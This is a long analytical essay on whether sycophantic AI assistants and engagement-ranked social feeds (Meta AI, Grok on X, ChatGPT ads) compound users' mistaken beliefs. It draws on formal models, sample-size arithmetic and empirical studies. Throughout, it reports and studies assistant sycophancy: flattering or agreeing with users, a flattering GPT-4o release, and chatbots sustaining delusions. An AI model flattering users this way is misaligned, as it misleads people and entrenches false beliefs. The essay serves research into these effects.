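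Experiments have tested some of these steps separately. A validating chatbot made people about 4 points more certain of their political views, and switching on X's ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists. But neither experiment measured whether people click, follow or post differently after a flattering conversation, the step that would connect the assistant to the feed.

A path with many steps can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose a chat raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose also that a rise of one standard deviation in confidence raises engagement with agreeing posts by 0.3, that the same rise in engagement raises the number of such posts in the feed by 0.5, and that the same rise in posts raises confidence by 0.1. If the effects are linear, the extra confidence that comes back to the user is:

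0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.003 standard deviations

That is 0.06 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. These numbers are invented, and the ranking step could be much larger, since a slight preference can make a feed lopsided within days. Even if that step were four times as large, the effect on the user would be only about a quarter of a point. The path can matter much only if the posts themselves are persuasive. They mostly weren't in the political experiments, but they might be for someone with no settled opinion, like Ruth.

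### Through shared data

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a conversation with an AI assistant can influence a user's feed before they click on anything. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalize the posts, videos and ads they see. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. More than a billion people a month were already using its assistant, Meta AI, counting use across all its apps.

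Meta's example concerns topics, not opinions. If the system records only that Ruth is interested in supplements, it could show her more criticism of them as well as more praise. If it also records her enthusiasm, it could favor posts that praise them. The announcement doesn't give the weight of a conversation relative to a like or a follow, so outsiders can't tell how much a conversation changes a feed.

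Meta promises not to show people ads based on conversations about their health, religious views, political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The promise doesn't mention posts, so it would allow a chat about migraines to bring Ruth posts about supplements, though not ads for them. Her questions about packaging and shipping probably wouldn't count as health questions.

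The rules also depend on where she lives. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, reports that as of December 6, 2026, Meta doesn't use chats to target ads in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and that users elsewhere have no setting to turn the targeting off. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, likewise found when Meta announced the change that the only way to opt out is not to use Meta AI. People can still adjust their feeds and ads with Meta's other controls. They can also keep Meta AI chats on WhatsApp from affecting what they see on Facebook or Instagram by leaving WhatsApp out of their Accounts Center, which links a person's Meta accounts.

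Data can also pass from feed to assistant. Instagram revised its privacy policy the day the change to feeds took effect. According to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), the new policy lets Meta use information from across its products to personalize its AI. The videos Ruth watches on Instagram could therefore influence what Meta AI tells her, though the policy doesn't show how often this happens.

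Meta has since added a source of data for both systems. Its *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) explains that Meta will use information from other companies, such as purchases on their websites, to personalize feeds and AI responses as well as ads. Users can refuse this through a setting called "Activity from other businesses". The change was due to begin in July in the US and some other countries, and Punto Informatico's *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed* reports that Europe is excluded for now.

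This is a shared input, not a coupling, because neither system's output has changed the other. It could still mislead Ruth if she buys the mineral from a shop that reports the sale to Meta. Her feed and her assistant might both start mentioning the mineral, and she could think everyone is talking about it when both are responding to her purchase.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of this changes beliefs. Meta could find out by withholding chat data from the feeds of a random group of users and surveying them later. Comparing Europeans with Americans would be a poor substitute, since their feeds and news differ in many other ways.

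### What X's feed takes from Grok

Some descriptions of X suggest an even closer connection between assistant and feed. PPC Land (2026) quotes the technology site VentureBeat, which described X's ranking system as built on an architecture "powered by" Grok. It doesn't follow that Grok's agreeableness affects which posts people see.

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations. Two models with the same architecture can do different jobs if their developers train them differently. xAI's *Phoenix*, the documentation for X's ranking model, explains that the model's core architecture comes from Grok-1, an older language model that xAI released publicly. The engineers adapted it to take in data about users and posts, and to score each post independently of the others competing for the same place.

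Sycophancy comes at least partly from preference training, whereas the ranking model, according to xAI's *x-algorithm*, learns to predict engagement. If Ruth tends to like posts she agrees with, the ranking model may well favor them. But a ranking model with any other architecture could learn to do the same, and the one X used before 2026 had no connection with Grok.

The chatbot reaches the feed when it replies to users in public threads. Its instructions are separate from the ranking code, and the company, now called SpaceXAI, publishes the two in different places.

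### Through posts

Ruth's post contained some of her assistant's phrases, so the 200 people who liked it were responding partly to the assistant's writing. If many people ask the same few assistants about the same idea, their posts may share arguments and leave out the same objections. This would fit the fall in distinctive ideas among product launches after ChatGPT came out, though the study that found the fall didn't identify its cause.

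A reader who sees ten such posts may count them as ten independent opinions. Suppose the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The number of independent posts that would carry as much information is:

10 ÷ (1 + 9r)

If r is 0.5, the ten posts provide less evidence than two independent posts would. The posts may look very different because each person tells a different story, but the same assistant could have given all these people the same mistaken reason to believe the supplement worked.

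Posts can also return to an assistant when it finds them in a web search or a user pastes one into the conversation. A stranger with migraines could ask whether the mineral works and get a summary of Ruth's post that makes one person's story look like a research finding. Ruth might get her own claim back from an assistant she had never told about it.

Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI influenced people's opinions while helping them write or search for information. These experiments don't show that the changed opinions then spread through a ranked feed.

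Counting the posts that people write with AI wouldn't measure that spread either. Someone who asks an assistant only to fix a post's spelling passes on none of the assistant's opinions, and an assistant that cites a social media post may be correcting it. A useful measure would have to record whether the assistant changed the claim and whether readers treated the result as new evidence.

### Through the training of new models

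Some posts and conversations are used to train the next generation of models. Instagram's revised policy lets Meta use people's posts, comments and conversations with its AI to develop that AI. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, October 2026) reported on new terms that will allow Meta to collect users' data for AI. People in the EU and UK can object to certain uses, at least for now.

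When models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced, they create a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues' "lock-in hypothesis" is that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, and each person then combines that announcement with their own measurements. People mistake the announcement for independent evidence. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

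number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Trust is the weight that one party gives to another's stated belief, where 1 means as much weight as it gives its own. The left side of the formula is the factor by which an old opinion is multiplied on each trip from the people to the AI and back. If the factor is 0.9, old opinions fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, old opinions grow by 10% on every trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors overwhelm later evidence.

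With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gives each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the left side equals each person's trust in the AI. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's stated belief more than their own, which is a much stronger condition.

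The AI in this model announces the same belief to everyone, so the group converges. A sycophantic assistant could instead tell two people who disagree that they are both right. The formula can also describe one person alone with an assistant. In that case, the product of the two trust values must exceed 1, which could happen if the assistant gives the user's opinion far more weight than its own information.

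The model doesn't include a feed either, because the people in it never hear from each other. But the underlying theorem applies to any pattern of trust, so a feed is easy to add. If everyone gives equal weight to everyone else's posts and mistakes them for independent evidence, we add the total weight a person gives those posts to the left side. If the assistant contributes 0.9 and the posts 0.2, the total is 1.1 and the group locks in, though neither source would have caused this alone. It is unknown whether real people trust either source this much.

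Qiu and colleagues then ran simulations in which the language model GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people revised their views after each announcement, for 200 rounds in the example the researchers show. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme of the scale.

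This is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts about the topic. Language models following these instructions may also converge more readily than real people, who have friends, jobs and long-held opinions.

Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on messages about morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

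They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version replaced an old one, since gradual changes in who used the service would be unlikely to cause a shift at exactly those moments. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, the results on all six measures pointed toward less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

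New versions of the model seem to have changed what people wrote about, but Qiu and colleagues don't know why. People may have used a better model for different tasks. The study also measured how varied people's ideas were, not whether anyone became surer of something false. A group's ideas can become less varied because its members have learned the right answer, so the study doesn't estimate distortion.

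This path is also much slower than the others. A new model may take months to arrive, and by then Ruth would probably have ordered her stock or given up the idea. Her post would also be a tiny part of the model's training data. This path matters more for beliefs that millions of people share for years.

### Through business incentives

Companies often measure both assistants and feeds by how many people use them. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, in September 2026. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. Feeds have long earned money from advertising, and some assistants now do as well. Zoltan lists where each one stood on December 6:

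| Assistant | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans, in 89 countries |
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 |
| Google's AI answers in Search | Inside the answers in 12 countries, in English only |
| Gemini app | None, though Google is reportedly hiring someone to add it |
| Meta AI | None in chats, but chats influence ads on Facebook and Instagram |
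| Grok | Promised to advertisers in August 2025, with no sign of a launch |
| Claude and Perplexity | None |

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. By the end of August, their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

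The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that linking chats to advertising probably gives Meta more reason to keep people chatting. If people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them, a company that sells ads could earn more from sycophancy. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how users could trust an assistant to put accuracy first if its developer had trained it to earn advertising revenue.

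OpenAI denies that it does this. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads won't influence answers and states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." As Zoltan points out, nobody outside the company can verify that ads leave the answers unchanged. The promise about time has some support, because in most campaigns advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases. A long conversation is therefore valuable to them only if the user acts on the ad. But more frequent use of ChatGPT still gives OpenAI more chances to show ads.

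Advertising can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o more than nine months before ChatGPT had any ads. A company that earns its money from subscriptions also wants its customers to come back.

Shared incentives aren't a coupling either. They could make an assistant more sycophantic and a feed more absorbing, and so increase the distortion from each, without either one strengthening the other.

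The ads Ruth sees also depend on the subject of the conversation. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) rules out ads near health topics, so she shouldn't see one when she asks about migraines. When she asks how to set up an online shop, she might see ads for web designers or packaging suppliers. These businesses profit if she goes ahead, whether or not her plan is good, and nobody is likely to pay for an ad advising her to keep her savings.

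## When the two together would compound

These paths would matter little if doctors, friends and experience corrected Ruth's mistakes faster than her assistant and her feed strengthened them. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how compounding depends on the balance between correction and reinforcement.

### A model of weekly rounds

Let b be Ruth's distortion, and let each round last a week. During the week, the outside world corrects a share r of her distortion. The assistant adds A × b, the feed adds F × b, and a data link between them, such as Meta's, adds C × b. At the end of the week:

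new b = b × (1 − r + A + F + C)

Distortion shrinks if the expression in brackets is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose r is 0.10, and A and F are both 0.06:

| What Ruth uses | Weekly multiplier | Distortion after 50 weeks, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| The assistant or the feed alone | 0.96 | 13% |
| Both | 1.02 | 2.7 times |
| Both, with a data link of C = 0.02 | 1.04 | 7.1 times |

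Either system alone only slows the correction, because 0.06 is less than r, but together they outpace it, because 0.12 is more than r. This doesn't require any special interaction between them, since each adds the same 6% a week whether or not Ruth uses the other.

An interaction effect appears anyway if someone measures the total distortion later. The effect is zero after one week, since the two systems together add 12% and each alone adds 6%. It grows to 24% of Ruth's original distortion after 10 weeks and 2.4 times the original after 50. Two research teams could therefore disagree about whether assistants and feeds interact just because one waited longer to measure.

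Only C is an interaction in the weekly rates, because a data link can't affect someone who uses just one of the systems. C is probably smaller than A or F, because the assistant and the feed each act on Ruth directly, while the data link works through several steps.

In the same sum, a negative A can offset the feed's effect on Ruth. Suppose a more absorbing feed has an F of 0.12, enough to give a multiplier of 1.02 by itself. After 50 weeks, her distortion would be 2.7 times the original. If her assistant tends to correct her, so that A is −0.04, the multiplier falls to 0.98, and 36% of the original distortion remains after 50 weeks.

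### A limit on growth

Distortion can't keep growing at a constant rate, because someone who is almost certain has little room to become more certain. A simple way to include this limit is to replace (A + F + C) × b with (A + F + C) × tanh(b). When b is small, tanh(b) is nearly equal to b, but it never exceeds 1, so the push from the two systems levels off while the correction keeps increasing with b.

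With this change, distortion settles at about 0.79 without the data link and 1.14 with it. If b is the gap in log-odds between Ruth's confidence and the 30% her evidence warrants, she ends up 49% confident without the link and 57% confident with it.

Ruth started out 50% confident. With both systems and no link, she would stay almost exactly at 50%, whereas with either system alone she would gradually return to 30%. The harm in this version is mainly that a mistaken belief lasts when it would otherwise have faded. With the same numbers but without the limit, she would be 81% confident after 50 weeks, or more than 99% confident with the link. The result therefore depends more on how growth levels off, which nobody has measured, than on the data link.

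### Why correction matters as much as reinforcement

The multiplier depends on the difference between reinforcement and correction, so a change in r affects it as much as an equal change in A or F. If r were 0.05 instead of 0.10, either system alone would have a multiplier of 1.01. With both systems and the limit on growth, Ruth's confidence would settle at about 82%, far above the 57% that the data link produced. If r were 0.15, distortion would shrink even with both systems and the link.

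Correction probably varies more from topic to topic than reinforcement does. Someone who is wrong about tomorrow's weather finds out within a day, while Ruth might wait months to learn whether her business works.

The systems can also change r itself. Experiments by Ibrahim and her colleagues suggest that a sycophantic chatbot might make people less inclined to talk a problem over with friends. If so, they lose a source of correction even if the chatbot hasn't made them more confident.

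An average can hide compounding that affects only some users. Suppose the multiplier is 0.96 for 90% of users and 1.04 for the other 10%. Without a limit on growth, average distortion would fall for 28 weeks, to 59% of its starting level, and then rise. In a six-month study that reported only averages, the problem would appear to be going away.

### Published models

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, come closest to modeling both systems. In their model, people get some of their information from an AI and the rest from one another. Errors that pass between people grow by an amplification factor, which stands for resharing, virality and ranking algorithms together. People also catch or forget some errors, and the AI retrains on whatever errors are circulating. If nobody filters the AI's output, errors die out only when:

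(1 − share of errors caught or forgotten) × (share of information from people × amplification + share from AI) < 1

Suppose people catch or forget 10% of errors, get 30% of their information from AI and the rest from each other, and amplify the errors they pass to each other by a factor of 1.2. People then contribute 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.756, to the growth factor for errors, and AI contributes 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Each is below 1, but they add up to 1.026, so errors grow. How quickly the AI retrains affects how fast errors grow, but not whether they grow.

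As in Ruth's model, the two influences add up and can cross a threshold together. But the formula also implies that AI can't destabilize a network that was stable without it, because it replaces conversations that would have amplified errors more. If people got all their information from one another, the left side would be 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, which is worse than with AI.

Ruth's model produces a different result because it adds the assistant's influence to that of an unchanged feed. Whether the feed's influence stays unchanged depends on how people spend their time. If Ruth asks an assistant instead of scrolling, the feed's influence (F) falls as the assistant's (A) rises, and the total may not increase. If she asks it about posts she would have read anyway, the two influences add together.

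The AI in Bos and Bosi's model passes the same average error to everyone, so it isn't sycophantic. The model also tracks only the size of errors, so two people who are wrong in opposite directions can't cancel each other out. It is an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, which makes it better suited to finding the threshold than to predicting how far beliefs go beyond it.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one clue about an unknown number. They repeatedly average their contacts' beliefs with a summary from an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs. They always reach a consensus, so distortion can't grow forever, but the consensus may be far from the average of the original clues.

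If the AI updates too quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced, and essentially no weighting of its training data reliably improves the consensus across different networks. If it updates more slowly, some weightings do. AIs that each learn from a narrower group or topic improve the consensus in every network Acemoglu and colleagues consider. They mention that groups whose posts attract more engagement may get more weight in training, which is one way a feed could matter, but they don't model a ranked feed.

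Ghosh and colleagues describe their network model as the first in which people hear from both a sycophantic chatbot and social contacts. An engagement-ranked feed might shift the group's average belief, but the model's ordinary contacts don't. They pull each person toward the average, and in the simplified equation for the whole group these pulls cancel out. Of the contacts, only the well-informed "teachers" shift the average, and their influence subtracts directly from the chatbot's. In Ruth's terms, the network can therefore raise r but has no F.

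Other models cover a feed without an assistant. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, found that many kinds of recommended content did little to change simulated users' opinions. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, proved that under certain conditions recommendations become less diverse when users favor what they already like. A model of the whole loop would need a chatbot that agrees with each user, a feed that responds to what that user does, and some outside evidence, but no published model appears to have all three.

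### What short experiments leave out

Adding an A from a chatbot experiment to an F from a feed experiment is difficult because A is the share by which an assistant increases an existing distortion, week after week. If one chat raises certainty by 4 points, the next might add another 4 points or nothing, and an experiment with only one chat can't show which. Such an experiment is also little help in estimating r, because participants have no time to see a doctor, talk to a skeptical friend or have another migraine before the final survey.

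The differences that matter are also tiny in the short run. If someone starts with a distortion of 20 points, a weekly multiplier of 0.98 leads to recovery and one of 1.02 to growth, but the results are only 0.8 points apart after the first week. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 9,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

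*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a different feedback loop. If Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each assistant learns from its own users, the assistants may drift apart politically and attract user bases that differ even more.

They measured the learning step by training copies of the same models on feedback from simulated audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies gave different answers to 12 to 41% of new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. For the choice step, they used an earlier experiment in which 1,884 people chose among four AI systems. They then combined the two steps in a simulation with 5,000 users and four assistants.

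In the simulation, the differences between assistants grew under some settings but not others, and the data couldn't establish which settings were realistic. In one task, the parties' choices differed by about 10 percentage points. That could mean people respond weakly to a noticeable political difference between assistants, or twice as strongly to a difference half as large. Depending on the interpretation, the simulated market fell above or below the threshold at which the differences grow. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that no one-shot experiment can show what repeated rounds would produce.

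*The Dynamics of Delusion* used 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other and how quickly that influence faded. A chatbot's delusional message lost half its influence on the user in about 0.8 of the user's turns, and half its influence on the chatbot's own later messages in 2.5 turns. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself did the most to sustain delusions.

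These estimates describe what people typed during conversations, not what they believed a week later. They can't be used as r in Ruth's model, and they come from people who had experienced severe delusions.

### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have varied both an assistant and a feed. The four-group test described earlier could compare an ordinary assistant with a less sycophantic one, and an ordinary feed with an altered one, over several months. Nobody would need to receive a product more harmful than the one they already use. The questions should have answers that experts know and participants don't, so that researchers can compare any rise in confidence with the evidence.

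Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let outsiders run such experiments without a company's help. An extension can also rearrange a feed, but it wouldn't affect phone apps. Only a company that owns both systems could add an experimental condition in which the data link between them is switched off.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. To estimate the average effect of the assistant, researchers compare one half of the sample with the other. To estimate the interaction, they compare two differences, each between two quarters of the sample, which doubles the standard error. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, works through the consequences in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If the average effect of changing the assistant were 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need roughly these numbers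 for an 80% chance of detecting each interaction:

| Size of the interaction, relative to the average effect | Sample needed, relative to the average effect | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | The same | 3,100 |
| Equal | 4 times | 12,500 |
| Half as large | 16 times | 50,000 |

The last figure is more than twice the number of participants in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. Surveying participants before the trial would halve the number needed if their initial answers explain half of the variation in their later ones.

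The first row is plausible. If the feed misled people with an ordinary assistant and had no effect on those with a less sycophantic one, the interaction would be twice the feed's average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise stresses that the required sample depends on the interaction's shape, but it warns that interactions are often modest.

A trial with 3,100 people would have a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect. If it did detect one, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average, because only an unusually high estimate would pass the significance test. Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving interactions out. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 experiments in leading economics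 journals that tested several treatments at once, and found that 19 ignored interactions in the analysis.

A longer trial could detect the interaction with fewer people. Suppose the altered versions cut A and F in Ruth's model from 0.06 to 0.02. After four weeks, the interaction would be only 12% as large as the assistant's average effect, and detecting it would take about 270 times as many people as detecting that effect. After 26 weeks, it would be 94% as large and take fewer than five times as many. A limit on growth would raise both multiples, but the longer trial would still need fewer people.

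The choice of topic would matter too. As with switching ranking off on X, a trial that altered the feeds of people who had followed supplement sellers for years might find little effect, and little interaction, even if ranking had originally helped to mislead them. Researchers would learn more from people who had only just become interested in the subject, like Ruth in her first week.

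## Evidence from places where assistants and feeds already meet

People on Reddit and X have posted text written by assistants alongside ordinary posts for years, and researchers can collect millions of these posts. Because nobody randomly assigned these users an assistant or a feed, the posts are much better evidence of what people wrote than of why they wrote it.

### Reddit's politics forum before and after ChatGPT

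In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from the three months on either side of the release and the same months a year earlier. Because political talk varies with the seasons, they subtracted the change across November 30, 2021 from the change across November 30, 2022.

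They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other in 2021, such as "gun violence" (liberal) and "illegal immigrants" (conservative). They then labeled each commenter liberal, conservative or neutral based on the average score of their comments from June through November 2021.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal authors moved about 0.003 toward the liberal end of the scale, and comments by conservative authors moved about as far toward the conservative end. Comments by neutral authors moved about a tenth as much. Most comments score so close to zero that a shift of 0.003 would put the median partisan comment among the 30% most extreme on its side.

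The US midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so they could also have explained the polarizing shift. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and did not find the same shift for any of those dates.

But the comparison has a weakness that these tests don't remove. The period used to label authors includes the fall of the comparison year. Suppose a woman with no particular slant happens to write about gun violence that fall. She gets a liberal label, and by winter her comments are back to normal:

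| | Fall score | Winter score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 2022–23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.01, so she seems to have become more liberal after ChatGPT came out, even though her comments didn't change that year. People with conservative labels would seem to become more conservative.

This error should be largest for people who post rarely, because an average of only a few comments is unreliable. Among liberals, the shift was about four times as large for less active authors as for the most active tenth. The error should also change direction when the false date is six months early, because the labeling period then falls after the date instead of before it. Less active authors did shift in the opposite direction in that test.

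Wang and colleagues instead think less active authors shifted more because they used ChatGPT more. These authors' comments did become longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be, which the labeling problem wouldn't explain. Both explanations may be partly right. Labeling authors using only comments written before September 2021 would help separate them.

### Replies that lean toward the post

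The researchers also compared replies that looked AI-assisted with replies that didn't. The AI-assisted ones shifted further from their writer's usual slant toward the stance of the post they answered. Liberals sounded more liberal when they answered other liberals, and less so when they answered conservatives. The shift was stronger among allies, so the net effect was polarizing.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, but it is an unusual kind, because a sycophantic assistant agrees with its user, and someone who pastes in an opponent's post usually wants a rebuttal. The scoring method could also explain the result. Assistants often restate a post before answering it, and the reply then picks up the post's vocabulary. By the same method, a liberal who explains what is wrong with the phrase "death tax" would score as more conservative.

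It is also unclear which replies people wrote with AI. The researchers used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. That share seems far too high for ChatGPT, which was at most three months old. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, although nine of the twelve months covered came before ChatGPT's release. The researchers report similar results with cutoffs of 10% and 50%, which somewhat reduces this concern, but a low score may often just mean that a person wrote a long, conventional comment.

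Comments also became slightly less toxic. A program that predicts what share of readers would call a comment toxic gave scores about 0.002 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile. Toxicity fell whether people were answering allies or opponents. Comments that looked human-written became more civil too, so Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum. However, the fall was clearest among the most active commenters, who showed the least sign of using AI, so something else may have caused it. More polite comments also don't show that people dislike their opponents any less.

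Wang and colleagues stress that their results concern what people expressed, not what they believed. The results also come from early adopters of early models. They didn't test whether Reddit's ranking showed agreeing replies to more people, so even a real shift would be evidence only that assistants influence what people post, not that a feed then amplifies that influence.

### Grok in public threads

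Since March 2025, Grok has been an in-feed assistant on X, meaning that it answers users publicly in threads. A stranger who doubted Ruth's post about her supplement could reply "@grok is this true?", and anyone reading the thread could see the answer.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the first twelve weeks. In about 80% of them, the user was responding to an existing post. Users most often asked for information (37%) or a check on a claim (18%). Another 12.5% asked Grok to take a side or help with an argument.

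Grok typically answered within three minutes, but few people saw its answers. X displayed the median answer 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. Most of Grok's answers are therefore unlikely to influence anyone except the person who asked and a few others in the thread. But the median doesn't reflect how many people saw the answers under the most popular posts, and those answers may account for much of Grok's total audience.

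In the sample, 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. This is limited evidence against compounding, which needs repeated rounds, because a random sample of exchanges understates how often people return. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant that answers on X, between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants, which implies a total of about 22 million. Bobek and colleagues therefore sampled only a small fraction of exchanges, and someone who had asked Grok ten questions would usually appear in their data once, if at all.

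A question such as "is this true?" gives a sycophantic assistant little to agree with, because it doesn't reveal which answer the person wants. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied such questions put to Grok in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true and the rest false, so it wasn't simply endorsing whatever people showed it or rejecting whatever they doubted. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

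Sycophancy is more likely when people ask Grok to support them in an argument. Users who appeared more than once in Bobek and colleagues' sample made such requests more often than those who appeared once (18.6% versus 10.3%). None of these studies measured how often Grok took the user's side.

### How accurate Grok is, and who asks it

Renault and colleagues compared the assistants with professional fact-checkers. In an early version of their study, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, the rates were much closer in a September 2026 version with 188 posts, at 57.9% and 59.3%. In that version, Grok disagreed with fact-checkers about as often as they disagreed with one another. Both rates are low, probably because many of the posts were hard to classify. The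 study tested a 2025 version of Grok.

Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. When both assistants rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. A person's choice of assistant can therefore change the answer they get. Choosing an assistant by party would be the first step in the loop that Törnberg and colleagues simulated, in which assistants grow further apart from one another, and so do their users. But the data don't show that either assistant learned from its users' politics.

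These answers can change what people believe. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 people checked headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right. The chatbots changed how much people trusted the headlines even when the chatbot's politics differed from the person's, but also when the chatbot was wrong.

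Asking Grok may also be a safer way to object. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 replies in which people corrected a false post themselves with 50 in which they brought in Grok. Within a day, 72% of the people who made the correction themselves had been personally attacked, compared with none of those who brought in Grok. The sample is small, and the two groups weren't doing quite the same thing, since someone who asks Grok whether a post is true hasn't told the author that it is false. But if objecting through Grok is less unpleasant, more people may do it, and a post like Ruth's could draw more disagreement.

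### Whether Grok displaces Community Notes

X already had a system for correcting posts, called Community Notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful.

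This agreement takes time, and most notes never reach it. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 15.6% received a note and only 3.3% had one on display when the researchers checked. Grok typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The two systems did tend to point the same way:

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
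|---|---|---|
| A volunteer wrote a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| X displayed such a note | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in this sample as accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under posts. A reader who doubted a true post could therefore get reassurance from Grok but not from a displayed note.

Researchers disagree about whether Grok adds to Community Notes or replaces it. Bobek and colleagues call the two complementary. They found that only 4.9% of the posts people asked Grok about received a note. After they allowed for a post's popularity, topic and other features, the number of questions to Grok didn't predict whether volunteers would write a helpful note.

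Renault and colleagues observed that volunteers proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch. According to the news site Indicator, they speculated that assistants may be "more of a substitute, rather than complement," but said they had no evidence of a causal effect. Indicator also describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before the launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below the projection.

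Bobek and colleagues' result doesn't rule out displacement. They compared posts with one another after Grok arrived, so they couldn't detect a decline across the whole platform. If some volunteers had stopped writing notes altogether because Grok seemed to be doing the job, every kind of post would have lost notes, and the comparison could look the same.

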